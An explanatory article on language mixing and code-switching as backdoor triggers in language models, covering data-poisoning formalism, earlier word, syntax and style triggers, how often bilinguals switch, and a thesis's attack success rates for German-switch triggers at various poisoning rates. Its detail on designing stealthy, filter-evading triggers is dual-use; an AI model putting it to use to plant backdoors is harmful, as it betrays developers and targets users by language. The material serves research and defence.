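# Code-switching and mixed scripts as backdoor triggers in language models

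## What a backdoor trigger is and why language mixing could serve as one

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. On every other input, the model works as users expect. For example, a film review classifier might sort thousands of reviews correctly but label a scathing one as positive because the letters "cf" appear in the middle of it. In a chatbot, the hidden behaviour could be an insult or a refusal to answer. The technique came from computer vision, where early attackers added a small square to some training images, and the resulting classifier mislabelled any picture containing the square.

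Researchers first used rare words as triggers in text, then sentence structures and writing styles, nearly all within one language. But many people mix languages or scripts when they write. They switch languages halfway through a sentence, spell Hindi with Latin letters, or put an English word in a line of Devanagari. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether such mixing can itself be a trigger. If it can, an attacker's trigger would look like the everyday writing of millions of people.

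### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Developers first pre-train a language model on a very large body of text, which gives it general ability, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a task. Each example pairs an input with the output the developer wants. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs are close to those in the examples.

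Altering some of those examples may be all an attacker needs to do. In the film-review case, the attacker takes a few negative reviews, adds the trigger to each and changes the label to "positive". These examples now contradict the rest of the data, and only the trigger sets them apart. A model that learns only the ordinary rule, that harsh words mean a negative review, gets all of them wrong. Training favours learning the trigger as an exception to that rule, because the model then gets these examples right as well and its total error is lower.

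Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, give a compact formal version. Let the clean training set be

$$D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its correct output. The attacker replaces part of $D$ with a poisoned subset $P$ and leaves the remainder, $C$, alone. Each example in $P$ has the form $(\tau(x), y^*)$: the function $\tau$ puts the trigger into the input, and $y^*$ is the output the attacker wants. The developer then trains on the union $D' = C \cup P$ in the usual way, by choosing the weights $\theta'$ that minimise the total loss:

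$$\theta' = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y) \in D'} L(F_\theta(x), y)$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and the loss $L$ measures how far its output is from the output in the data. The attack has worked if $F_{\theta'}(x)$ is still the correct answer for ordinary inputs while $F_{\theta'}(\tau(x))$ is $y^*$. The same loss applies to $C$ and $P$, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the training procedure. The trigger $\tau$ can be any change to the text that the model can recognise, not only an inserted word, so a change of language could serve as one.

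Studies differ in how much control they assume the attacker has. In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) assume an attacker who composes the poisoned data but doesn't control the training run or know the model's architecture. This threat is realistic because, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, organisations often collect fine-tuning data from crowdworkers and open-source contributors and have trouble vetting it. Their survey lists three other ways to plant a backdoor: editing the weights directly, publishing a poisoned adapter (a small add-on file that users merge into a model), and uploading data to a company's fine-tuning service.

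A stronger attacker runs the whole training process and publishes the finished weights for others to download. The victim then fine-tunes the model on clean data and may unknowingly overwrite the backdoor. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) studies this case and found that the backdoor's survival depended on how well the attacker could guess the victim's data. When the attacker had the victim's own film-review dataset, plain poisoning survived fine-tuning and flipped 100% of the negative test reviews to positive. It also reached 100% with Yelp or Amazon reviews as a substitute, but only 14.5% with IMDb reviews. Kurita and colleagues then changed the training objective, which an attacker who controls only the data cannot do, to penalise conflict between the poisoning and the expected fine-tuning. This raised the IMDb figure to 99.8%.

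### Three measures, and what they leave out

An example shows how researchers score an attack. The dataset sizes come from Lackner's (2026) master's thesis, *CS-Backdoor Attack*, which tests switches between English and German as triggers, but the results are invented. The attacker alters 200 of the 4,000 film reviews in the training set, a poisoning rate of 5%. After training, the researcher gives the model 500 negative reviews that contain the trigger. If the model labels 480 of them positive, the attack success rate is 480/500, or 96%. The researcher then tests the model on 500 ordinary reviews without the trigger. If it labels 455 correctly, its clean performance is 91%. To see how much the backdoor has reduced clean performance, the researcher compares this score with that of a model trained the same way on unpoisoned data. A drop from 92% would be very small, but someone would probably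 notice a drop from 97%.

The attack success rate also needs a baseline, since an unpoisoned model can produce the attacker's output through ordinary error. In the experiment by Kurita and colleagues, the unpoisoned model already misread 4.2% of the negative reviews as positive. The baseline can be much higher. Kim and Lee planted a backdoor that made chat models refuse to answer when a request had an unusual sentence structure. An unpoisoned Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, refused 33% of the triggered requests, probably because rewriting them to fit that structure had garbled many of them. The poisoned version refused 87%, so a good part of that figure is not due to the backdoor.

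None of these measures counts false activations, when a backdoor fires on an innocent user's text. This omission hardly matters for a trigger like "cf", but it is serious when the trigger is a switch from English to German. An English-only test set, such as the film reviews in many of these experiments, contains no innocent switches, so it cannot reveal the problem.

### Tokens and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number for how unexpected a text is. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

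$$\text{PPL} = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})} \right)^{1/n}$$

If the model gives every token in a ten-token sentence a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Replacing one of these tokens with something the model rates at one in a million raises the perplexity to about 32, and deleting that token brings it back to 10. Some defences use this effect by removing words one at a time and discarding those whose removal makes the text much less surprising to the model.

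A text's perplexity depends on the model used to measure it. The filter that Kim and Lee tested uses GPT-2, an older OpenAI model trained on English text. GPT-2 will probably assign high perplexity to English text with a German word in it, whether the text is a poisoned example or a message from a bilingual student. High perplexity in mixed-language text is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and low perplexity is reassuring only if the model was trained on the languages involved.

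### From rare words to sentence structure and style

Kurita and colleagues used five meaningless two-letter strings as triggers, including "cf". Adding "cf" to a sentence about a "lifeless movie" raised the poisoned model's confidence in a positive label from 0.10% to 100%. They chose rare strings because a common word such as "the" would activate the backdoor on unrelated text and reveal it, and because ordinary fine-tuning would overwrite what the model had learned about a frequent word. But a rare string in the middle of a sentence is easy for a reader or a perplexity filter to detect. In Kim and Lee's tests on Llama 2 7B, the filter cut the success rate of "cf" from 84% to 29%.

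The basic difficulty with fixed-token triggers, which always use the same word or string, is that two of Chen and colleagues' requirements for a good trigger conflict. The trigger should overlap as little as possible with clean data, but it should also avoid low-frequency words. Their attempts included swapping a word for a synonym ("ideas" for "concepts"), changing the tense of a verb, and editing or hiding single characters. Small edits can change the meaning of text more easily than that of an image. For example, adding one letter turns "not" into "knot" and may reverse the meaning of the sentence.

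Another attack, SOS, activates only when several chosen words occur together, which reduces false activation from ordinary uses of a single word. But the trigger still consists of particular words, and the attacker has to work all of them into the text.

Pattern triggers have no fixed wording. HiddenKiller, an attack from 2021, uses a program to paraphrase each poisoned input into one grammatical template: a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject, a verb phrase and a full stop. "When the lights came up, half the audience had left" roughly fits this template. StyleBkd, from the same year, rewrites the text in the style of the Bible or of poetry, and *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports a success rate above 90% for it. Neither attack relies on a single suspicious word that a filter could delete. In Kim and Lee's tests, the filter that was much more effective against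 "cf" lowered the syntactic trigger's success rate only from 96% to 87%.

Researchers disagree about how much effectiveness stealthier triggers lose. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) says that triggers built on syntax or style are stealthier than words but work less well. There is little evidence that this holds generally. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) reports success rates between 97% and 100% for five syntactic templates on film reviews, compared with 100% for rare words, using BERT, an older Google model for classifying text. With a newer model, the order can reverse. Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of the training data for Qwen3 8B, a Chinese open-weight model, to make it abusive when triggered. The word trigger "cf" succeeded 49% of the time, and the syntactic trigger 88%.

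The text these triggers produce is a more serious problem. According to *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023), the template that HiddenKiller uses accounts for about 0.01% of the sentences in a standard set of film reviews, so a batch of poisoned examples stands out to anyone who counts sentence structures. The paraphrasing can also destroy the meaning. Kim and Lee show a question about the average speed of a car that covers 120 miles in two hours; after the syntactic rewrite, it ends "it's an average per hour" and is no longer a question. Style triggers have similar limits, and a request for spreadsheet help written in biblical style would be easy to notice. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), who propose a trigger built from several languages in *CL-Attack*, object that syntax and style triggers do not suit every text and may change its meaning.

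Researchers still use these older triggers as standard test cases. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) tests its defence on rare tokens, a fixed phrase and HiddenKiller. Good results on these triggers don't show whether a defence works when the trigger is a change of language.

### What language mixing offers an attacker

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one sentence, text or conversation. Lackner cites "Ich kann heute nicht kommen because I'm ill", whose German half means "I cannot come today". Transliteration means writing a language in a script other than its usual one, as in "Mujhe yeh film bahut pasand aayi", which is Hindi in Latin letters for "I liked this film a lot". Mixed-script text contains characters from more than one writing system, as in "यह movie बहुत अच्छी थी" ("This movie was very good"). Someone can also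 mix scripts to disguise an English word, by replacing one of its letters with a look-alike from another alphabet.

In theory, mixing languages eases the conflict between the requirements that Chen and colleagues describe. Lackner notes that datasets with code-switching are scarce, so in much fine-tuning data a switch would be unusual enough for a model to learn as a signal. Elsewhere, code-switching is common, particularly in informal writing. A competent translation of three words preserves the sentence's meaning. An attacker can also translate part of nearly any text, whereas many sentences are hard to rewrite to fit a grammatical template. The wording can change every time, because the model only has to recognise that a switch has occurred, or where. Li and colleagues count cross-lingual cues among known triggers and suggest thinking of triggers as conditional patterns instead of single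 strings.

The language of a prompt is also a clue to who wrote it. *BadLingual* (2025) makes a whole language the trigger, so that German speakers, for example, receive biased answers while everyone else gets normal ones. The victims supply this trigger by writing as they normally do, whereas the attacker or an unwitting user has to insert a secret string.

This everyday use is also the idea's obvious weakness. If any switch into German sets off the backdoor, bilingual users will set it off constantly, and some will complain. Lackner expected a related problem, that multilingual models might not distinguish planted switches from natural ones, and therefore tied most of the triggers to an extra condition, such as the position of the switched words. A narrower condition should lead to fewer accidental activations, but it also requires the model to learn a subtler pattern.

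Language mixing is therefore a good trigger if it works reliably and passes as ordinary text. The attack success rate has to be high at a low poisoning rate, and well above what an unpoisoned model would produce, with little loss of clean performance. A bilingual reader should find the sentence natural and its meaning intact, which is a stricter requirement than a low perplexity score. Innocent writers should also not trigger the backdoor so often that people discover it.

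Defenders usually know neither the form of a backdoor trigger nor which training examples the attacker altered. An auditor who suspects a single rare word can at least work through a vocabulary list. No such list exists for patterns such as "the first three words are in another language", so the auditor has to think of the pattern before testing for it.

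## How people mix languages, and how often a trigger would fire by accident

How often innocent users would set off a language-mixing backdoor depends on where bilinguals switch languages and how often they do it. Poplack's *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL* (1980) supplied much of the vocabulary for describing this. It used 66 hours of recorded speech from 20 Puerto Ricans in East Harlem, New York. Pedro Pedraza, a member of the community, made the recordings. An outsider would probably have heard less mixing, since one bilingual whom Poplack had studied earlier switched four times as often with people from the same ethnic group as with others.

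### Where speakers switch

Poplack sorted the 1,835 switches in these recordings into three types. A between-sentence switch changes language at a sentence boundary. A tag switch adds a short expression such as "you know" or "I mean", which fits almost anywhere without affecting the grammar around it. A within-sentence switch, as in "Why make Carol sentarse atrás" ("sit in the back"), is the hardest because the speaker has to fit two grammars together. About 46% of the switches were within-sentence. Fluent bilinguals used this type more (53% of their switches) than people who spoke mainly Spanish (31%).

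Of 412 tag switches, 403 put an English tag into Spanish speech and only nine did the reverse. In this community, a backdoor triggered by English tags in Spanish text would often fire by accident, while the reverse trigger almost never would.

Poplack proposed two rules for where switches occur. Under the equivalence constraint, speakers tend to switch where both languages have the same word order. English puts the pronoun after the verb in "told him", while Spanish puts it before the verb in "le dije", so a speaker can switch after the whole phrase but not in the middle. The free-morpheme constraint rules out a switch between a word and an ending that cannot stand alone, as in "eat-iendo", which attaches the Spanish equivalent of "-ing" to an English verb. Fewer than 1% of the recorded switches broke either rule, even though some speakers were far from fluent in English.

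These rules make it hard for an attacker to find a switch that is both rare and inconspicuous. A switch between "told" and "him" would hardly ever occur by accident, but a bilingual who read the poisoned data would see that it was wrong. A switch that looks right is one that people also make innocently, so it could fire the trigger by accident. In Poplack's recordings, switches within a sentence came most often between a word like "the" and its noun (19%), then between a verb and its object (12%).

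Later linguists found cases that the equivalence constraint gets wrong. *Generative approaches to code-switching*, a chapter in a 2009 Cambridge handbook, gives the example "The students habían visto la película italiana" ("had seen the Italian film"), which Spanish–English bilinguals accept. They reject the version with "had visto", although both languages order these words the same way. The chapter also argues that a good theory would have no special rules for mixed speech and would derive the restrictions from the two grammars alone. Several researchers have reported counterexamples to the free-morpheme constraint, but it is hard to tell whether they count, because Poplack exempts words that speakers have adapted to the sounds of the other language.

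Poplack (2013), in *The second decade (1973–1983)*, replied that relatively few of the supposed counterexamples actually came from bilinguals, and that most of those against the equivalence constraint involved single words, which follow different rules. According to Deuchar (2025), in *Standing on the shoulders of giants*, linguists now tend to see the equivalence constraint as something that makes switching easier rather than as a strict rule. A strong tendency is enough for estimating how often a trigger would fire by accident.

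### One language as the frame

In Carol Myers-Scotton's Matrix Language Frame model, the two languages have unequal roles. The matrix language supplies a clause's word order and grammatical elements such as subject-verb agreement, while the embedded language contributes content words or self-contained phrases. Deuchar quotes a Welsh sentence containing "ryw alley bach" ("some little alley"). The noun is English, but the adjective follows it, as Welsh grammar requires, and the verb at the start of the sentence is also Welsh, so Welsh is the matrix language.

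The linguist Jeff MacSwan rejects the idea of a matrix language, a single language that supplies the grammatical frame of a mixed clause, and thinks the two languages' grammars are enough to explain mixed speech. *A Response to MacSwan (2005)* (Jake, 2005) answers that a theory has to explain why only one language supplies the frame when either could.

A more practical objection is that the matrix language can be hard to identify. Nguyen, in *The moment of truth*, points out that Vietnamese and English both use subject-verb-object order and that Vietnamese has almost no word endings, so the usual clues are missing. *Rethinking the matrix language* notes that support for the model has come largely from language pairs that differ greatly in word order or word endings. The handbook chapter that sets out the model, *A universal model of code-switching and bilingual language processing and production*,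 also limits it to speech in which one language supplies all the grammar of a clause, and accepts that blends of two grammars may turn out to be more common.

For some language pairs, though, people can label the matrix language consistently. In *COMI-LINGUA* (Sheth, Beniwal and Singh, 2025), three bilingual annotators labeled each example in a large collection of Hindi–English text. Their agreement was at least 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning, an open-weight model identified the matrix language with a score of 98.77 out of 100. A model can therefore learn which language frames a sentence, whatever the words are, and an attacker could in principle use this property as the trigger.

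### A switch or a borrowed word?

Russian–English bilinguals sometimes say "na grass-e" for "on the grass", adding a Russian case ending to the English noun. This is code-switching in Myers-Scotton's model, because an English word sits in a Russian grammatical frame, but it is borrowing by Poplack's later criteria, because "grass" behaves grammatically like any Russian noun.

Poplack originally relied partly on pronunciation to tell switches from borrowings. "Leo un magazine" ("I read a magazine") contained a switch if the speaker pronounced "magazine" as in English, but not if they pronounced it as in Spanish. This test doesn't work for written prompts, and Poplack gave it up for speech as well because pronunciation varies too much. The 2013 article relies on grammar instead. It concludes that nearly all single foreign words are borrowings, even when someone uses them for the first time,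 and that the 1980 study misclassified many of them as switches. Single words make up the vast majority of mixing, so switches are fairly rare under this definition but common under one that counts single words.

Other linguists disagree about how to tell switches from borrowings. Lackner explains that Myers-Scotton places the two on a continuum and asks whether a word is established enough to recur, while Penelope Gardner-Chloros thinks no reliable test exists for single words at a given moment. The question is still open, and a July 2026 journal article, *On the Status of English-Origin Nouns in Vietnamese Discourse*, examines whether English nouns in the Vietnamese of bilingual Australians are loanwords, one-off borrowings or switches.

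The dispute matters for backdoors because it affects what counts as the trigger. Suppose an attacker wants a backdoor to fire when an English text contains one German word. "Kindergarten" and "angst" are German words, but they are also in English dictionaries. A model that treats them as German will misbehave for people who speak no German. A model that has learned to ignore established loanwords will have fewer false activations, but the attacker cannot be sure which words it ignores. An auditor who wants to estimate the number of false activations also has to decide which words count as German, usually with software that labels the language of each word, and may classify some words differently from the model.

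Counting all single words together can also be misleading, since a few kinds of word may account for most of them. In *Borrowing or Code-switching*, Nguyen found that 164 of 196 single Vietnamese words in bilinguals' English conversation were kinship terms. If a backdoor responded to any Vietnamese word in an English sentence, people would mostly set it off by mentioning or addressing relatives. Switches of several words largely avoid the problem, because few people would mistake a whole German clause for English.

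### How common mixing is

About 43% of the world's population is bilingual and another 13% trilingual, according to *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025). These figures are rough, come partly from a language-tutoring company's website, and don't show how many of these people mix languages.

Recorded conversations are better evidence. Deuchar and colleagues counted the clauses with words from both languages in three bilingual communities and identified the matrix language of each.

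| Community | Languages | Clauses that mix languages | Usual matrix language of mixed clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wales | Welsh and English | 9% | Welsh (99%) |
| Miami | Spanish and English | just under 12% | Spanish (63%) |
| Patagonia, Argentina | Welsh and Spanish | 5.5% | Welsh (90%) |

The Miami figure is not quite comparable with the others. It may be too high because its sample included only clauses with a noun and a word like "the" or "a", where Poplack found the most within-sentence switches. All three figures leave out switches between clauses and between sentences.

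The share of messages that mix languages could be much higher than the share of clauses that do. If 9% of clauses were mixed, independently of one another, 61% of ten-clause messages would contain at least one mixed clause. The real share is lower because some people mix languages far more than others. Two of Poplack's speakers switched only once in two and a half hours, while another produced 354 of the 1,835 switches.

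None of these figures covers typed prompts. People who mix languages with friends may use only one with a chatbot, either to be formal or because they expect it to handle mixed language badly. Others may mix more in writing than in speech, particularly where typing Hindi in Latin letters is normal.

Researchers who work with written text often measure the amount of mixing with the Code-Mixing Index:

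$$\text{CMI} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{w_{\max}}{n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words that belong to an identifiable language, which excludes items such as numbers and emojis, and $w_{\max}$ is the number of words from the most common language. A text in one language scores 0. The sentence "I told my hermana that the fiesta starts at ocho" has seven English words and three Spanish ones ("sister", "party" and "eight"), so its index is 100 × (1 − 7/10) = 30. But "fiesta" is also in English dictionaries, and if the software labels it as English, the index falls to 20.

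The index also doesn't depend on word order. "I told my sister that dinner is en mi casa" ("at my house") scores 30 as well, but the language changes only once, compared with five times in the first sentence. A backdoor that responds to the position or number of switches could fire on one of these sentences and not the other. For an auditor, a normal average index is therefore weak evidence that a dataset contains no such trigger.

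### The arithmetic of false activations

An example with invented figures shows how hard it is to find a trigger that looks natural but seldom fires by accident. Suppose that innocent users send a chatbot 1,000,000 prompts, that 2% of these mix languages, and that a tenth of the mixed prompts match the trigger pattern. The number of false activations is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 2{,}000$$

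If the attacker also requires the switched words to appear in a particular position, and one in 50 of the matching prompts meets that requirement, 40 false activations remain.

But the narrower pattern is more conspicuous in the training data. As in the earlier film-review example, the attacker here is assumed to poison 200 of 4,000 training examples. The second column of numbers shows how many of 4,000 clean examples would match each pattern, if clean training text contains it as often as the prompts do.

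| Trigger pattern | False activations per million prompts | Matches expected in 4,000 clean examples | Poisoned examples compared with expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mixing | 20,000 | 80 | 2.5 times as many |
| The chosen pattern | 2,000 | 8 | 25 times as many |
| The pattern plus the condition | 40 | 0.16 | 1,250 times as many |

Each time an attacker narrows the pattern, false activations fall and the poisoned examples become more unusual as a group, by the same factor. But a bilingual who reads one poisoned example may see an ordinary mixed sentence. The pattern's excess frequency shows up only when someone counts the right feature across the whole dataset. This makes the tradeoff less severe for the attacker, as long as readers don't notice the extra condition.

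The estimate of 40 also depends on the model learning the full condition. If it learns only that a switch has occurred, the number goes back up to 20,000. Testing a backdoored model on near misses, such as the right languages in the wrong order, can show whether this has happened.

Users' habits can also make the estimate too low. If the extra condition is that the foreign words come first, anyone who opens every message with "Hola" and continues in English meets it every time, so the true proportion may be far higher than one in 50. If a bank in a bilingual city used the same model and 30% of its million prompts were mixed, false activations would rise from 2,000 to 30,000, or from 40 to 600 with the extra condition.

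An average over all users also doesn't show that the accidental firings affect only people who mix languages. If 2,000 people wrote the 20,000 mixed prompts in the original example, the broader trigger would fire once per person on average, and never for anyone else. With the extra condition, it would fire about once for every 50 of these people.

Whether they would notice depends on what the backdoor does. An unprovoked insult would probably lead to a complaint, but a wrong label on a film review looks like any other mistake. A classifier that is 91% accurate already mislabels 90,000 of every million reviews. Another 2,000 errors would barely change that total, although they could double the error rate on mixed-language reviews. Even that might not raise suspicion, because multilingual models generally do worse on mixed text, as Sheth, Sinha and colleagues report in their survey. An attacker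 who only wants to flip labels can therefore tolerate many more false activations than one who wants the model to produce abuse.

Ordinary word triggers have a similar problem when vocabulary differs by region. *EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a backdoor triggered by "truck". Americans would set it off by accident in everyday messages, while British users, who often say "lorry", would not set it off even if the attacker wanted them to. British testers might therefore miss a backdoor that American users set off every day.

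Even among the same speakers of the same two languages, one mixing pattern can be far more common than another. In Deuchar's Welsh recordings, about one clause in eleven has English words in a Welsh grammatical frame, but only about one in a thousand has Welsh words in an English frame. A backdoor triggered by the first pattern would therefore fire by accident roughly a hundred times as often as one triggered by the second.

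## Switches inside a sentence as triggers

Two research projects have used a change of language inside a sentence as a backdoor trigger. Jin, Fan and colleagues presented the first, *Dangerous Language Habits!*, at the CIKM conference in November 2025. According to Lackner, they replaced parts of English texts with Hindi items from a list prepared in advance. The language changed inside a word, between words or between sentences. They tested the attack on three English classification datasets and five models, from BERT to Llama 2 7B. Its success rate was between 88.40% and 95.77%, with no loss of accuracy on clean text.

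A model could reach these rates by memorising the Hindi items, as it would memorise "cf", without learning anything about language mixing. The backdoor would then have a set of fixed-token triggers, and an auditor who guessed the list could test each item. False activations would also depend on the list, since the Hindi word for "is" appears in many mixed messages and a technical term rarely would. The attack also assumes a lot of access to the data. At the highest poisoning rate, 15%, an attacker would have to alter 3,750 examples in a training set of 25,000, the size of one of the datasets.

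Lackner's thesis tests a looser trigger with less data. The attacker alters 200 of 4,000 training examples and has no control over the training. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, translates whatever English words are in the chosen position into German, using the whole text as context, so there is no list of trigger words. Lackner fine-tuned three models that can handle both languages: Qwen 2.5 1.5B from Alibaba, Gemma 3 4B from Google and Llama 3 8B from Meta.

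### Eight ways to put German into a film review

The main experiment uses film reviews averaging just under nine tokens. The attacker wants the model to label negative reviews as positive when the trigger is present. Lackner illustrates the patterns with a review that starts "but one thing's for sure", continues with "it never comes close" and ends "either funny or scary". The table gives the German that each pattern puts into this review, and the attack success rates before any defence.

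| What becomes German | In the example | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random word | es ("it") | 92.2% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| First adjective | lustig ("funny") | 95.8% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| First word | aber ("but") | 97.4% | 85.6% | 76.2% |
| Last word | gruselig ("scary") | 96.2% | 95.8% | 90.8% |
| First noun phrase | eine Sache ("one thing") | 96.0% | 93.6% | 84.4% |
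| First three words | aber eine Sache | 99.6% | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Last three words | lustig oder gruselig | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| The whole review, after an English instruction | everything | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

Poisoning hardly changed accuracy on ordinary reviews. The unpoisoned models labelled 93.4%, 91.6% and 87.8% of them correctly, and every backdoored model was within two percentage points of its unpoisoned counterpart.

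Lackner does not report how often the unpoisoned models misclassified the switched reviews. They got between 7% and 12% of ordinary reviews wrong, and a German word could raise that rate, particularly if it replaces the adjective that expresses the verdict. Some of Llama's 36.6% for adjectives may therefore be ordinary error. The error rate is probably low when the first three words are switched, because reviews with this trigger lie among the ordinary negative ones in a plot of the unpoisoned Qwen model's internal representations. Ordinary error could not explain rates of 97% or more.

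The pattern in the last row has the highest rates but is the least useful as a hidden trigger. Lackner counts it as a switch between sentences, because an English instruction comes before the German review. Many developers write their instructions in English whatever language their customers use. In their products, the backdoor could fire on every negative German review, including those by people who never mix languages.

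### Why position and length help

A fixed position makes the trigger easier to learn. Gemma's success rate rose from 47.6% when the German word could be anywhere to 85.6% when it was always the first word. Llama's rose from 63.6% to 76.2%, and Qwen's from 92.2% to 97.4%. Lackner's explanation is that a position shared by all the poisoned examples is a more consistent signal. The model can look for German in one place and ignore the rest of the review.

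Lackner's expectation that models would confuse planted switches with natural ones fits Gemma and Llama but not Qwen, which learned the random switch well.

Switching a word in a fixed grammatical role was less dependable than switching one in a fixed position. On Gemma, switching the first adjective worked much better than switching a random word, but on Llama it worked much worse. Lackner gives one figure for each model and pattern, so it is unclear how much of this difference between the models would remain if someone repeated the training.

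Extending the switch from the first word to the first three raised the success rate from 85.6% to 99.2% on Gemma and from 76.2% to 97.4% on Llama. One likely reason is that a single switched word can be invisible. German and English share many spellings, such as "in", "so" and "film", and names usually stay the same in translation. If one switched word in ten looked the same in both languages, a one-word trigger would be missing from 10% of the reviews that were supposed to contain it. With three words, and assuming that each is independent of the others, all of them would look English in only

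$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1% of the reviews. Invisible switches do damage twice. In training, they leave a negative review with a positive label and no visible reason for it, which blurs the pattern. In testing, they count as failures of a backdoor that had nothing to respond to.

Real words are not independent, and the failures that Lackner inspected have a common structure. Several of the reviews begin with a possessive name followed by a word that exists in both languages, such as "Schaeffer's Film" or "Tartakovskys Team". In these reviews, the translation changed a capital letter or removed an apostrophe, and the model correctly labelled what still looked like an English review as negative. Another failed text begins with a comma, a German abbreviation and a name, and the comma seems to have taken one of the three places.

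These failures also show that capital letters alone don't set off the backdoor. The English reviews in Lackner's examples are in lower case, while the translated nouns have the capitals that German requires. "Film" and "Team" are capitalized too, but they didn't trigger it.

The noun phrase pattern also usually switches more than one word, but its length and position vary. It was less successful than switching the first three words on every model, with the largest gap on Llama (84.4% against 97.4%). Lackner did not test three consecutive German words at a random position, which would have separated the effects of length and position more cleanly.

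### A harder test, with German in the clean data

All the clean reviews are in English, so training did not discourage the models from treating any German word as the trigger. They may have learned a rule such as "German near the beginning", or even a short list of words. English sentences often start with "the", "a" or "it", so a few German equivalents would recur in the 200 poisoned reviews and the test set. If the models learned those words, the trigger would be closer to Jin and colleagues' list than it appears.

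Lackner's second experiment makes these shortcuts harder, because half of the 4,000 examples are in English and half in German. Each example has a passage averaging about 123 tokens, a question about it and a short answer. The attacker wants the model to answer "42" whatever the question is. An unpoisoned model would rarely give this answer by chance, so the missing baseline matters much less here. Lackner tested the three patterns below.

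| What becomes German | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word of the question | 6.2% | 17.6% | 14.4% |
| First three words of the question | 22.6% | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| First sentence of the passage | 14.4% | 17.4% | 44.0% |

Lackner suggests that a single word failed here because the inputs are much longer. Shared spelling may also have contributed. The German for "what" is "was", so one poisoned question begins "Was is the average elevation", which looks more like a typing mistake than a change of language. With three words in German, the question begins "Was ist die average elevation", and the change of language is obvious.

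The rate for the between-sentence switch fell from nearly 100% on the reviews to 44.0% or less. Lackner points out that the two versions differ a great deal. In the reviews, the triggered text was entirely in German and no clean text was. Here, one German sentence comes before several English ones, and passages that begin in German are also common in the clean data. The model therefore has to detect the change of language after the first sentence, which may be far from the question.

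Another comparison supports the idea that German in the clean data makes the trigger harder to learn. When Lackner used only English examples, the success rate of the first three words on Qwen was 78.0%, compared with 22.6% on the English–German mixture. Gemma and Llama both reached 99.5%, so the easier setting mattered less for them. On a mixture of English and Spanish examples, the rates were 60.5% for Qwen and 98.5% for the other two.

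The clean scores are evidence that Gemma and Llama learned to distinguish German questions from English ones that begin in German. Lackner scores answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answer. With the three-word trigger, Llama scored 0.647 on clean examples, compared with 0.654 without a backdoor, and Gemma scored 0.652, compared with 0.667. If the clean test set is also about half German, answering "42" to every German question would have roughly halved these scores. This makes the result better evidence for a true pattern trigger than the higher rates on film reviews.

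The patterns that worked badly did more harm to clean performance. Clean scores fell by 0.03 to 0.04 on all three models when the trigger was the first word or the first sentence. The models may have answered "42" to some clean questions because they had not learned when to give that answer. Doing so on about one clean question in twenty would be enough to cause a drop this large. Lackner does not report how many clean answers were "42", although this would be easy to count and would directly measure false activation.

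When the three-word trigger failed on questions, the cause was often different from that on reviews. One question, about how many languages Stanisław Lem's books have appeared in, begins with three unmistakably German words, yet the model gave the correct answer, 41. In another case the correct answer was 40. Lackner noticed that the correct answers in such failures were close to 42, the attacker's answer. A similar number in the passage may compete more strongly with the attacker's answer than a name or date would, but Lackner did not test this.

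### How many poisoned examples the trigger needs

Lackner also varied the poisoning rate for the three-word trigger. The table gives Gemma's attack success rates.

| Poisoned examples out of 4,000 | Film reviews | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (1%) | 38.2% | 5.6% |
| 100 (2.5%) | 79.4% | 43.2% |
| 140 (3.5%) | 89.8% | 87.6% |
| 200 (5%) | 99.2% | 96.6% |
| 400 (10%) | 98.2% | 99.2% |

The other two models showed a similar pattern on film reviews. With 40 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 24.4% of the time on Qwen and 45.8% on Llama. With 100, those rates rose to 89.4% and 81.8%. Going from 200 to 400 did not improve the attack on any of the three models, so poisoning the extra reviews would only have made discovery more likely.

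Question answering needed more poisoned data, and the attack's success rate could rise suddenly. With 140 poisoned examples, neither Qwen nor Llama exceeded 26%. With 200, Llama reached 97.6% but Qwen only 22.6%. Qwen needed 400 to reach 97.0%. An attacker who can't experiment on the victim's model would have trouble predicting how many examples are needed. Lackner always used 4,000 examples in total, so it is unclear whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. If it depends on their share, a developer who adds enough clean data from other sources could unknowingly dilute the attack.

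Llama and Gemma also needed more training to learn the subtler triggers. Lackner's models normally made two passes over the training data. With only one pass over the film reviews, the random-word trigger's success rate fell from 63.6% to 32.8% on Llama and from 47.6% to 29.2% on Gemma. The rate for the first three words fell from 97.4% to 84.6% on Llama but only to 96.8% on Gemma. The rate for fully German reviews stayed above 98% on both. Qwen's rates barely changed for any pattern.

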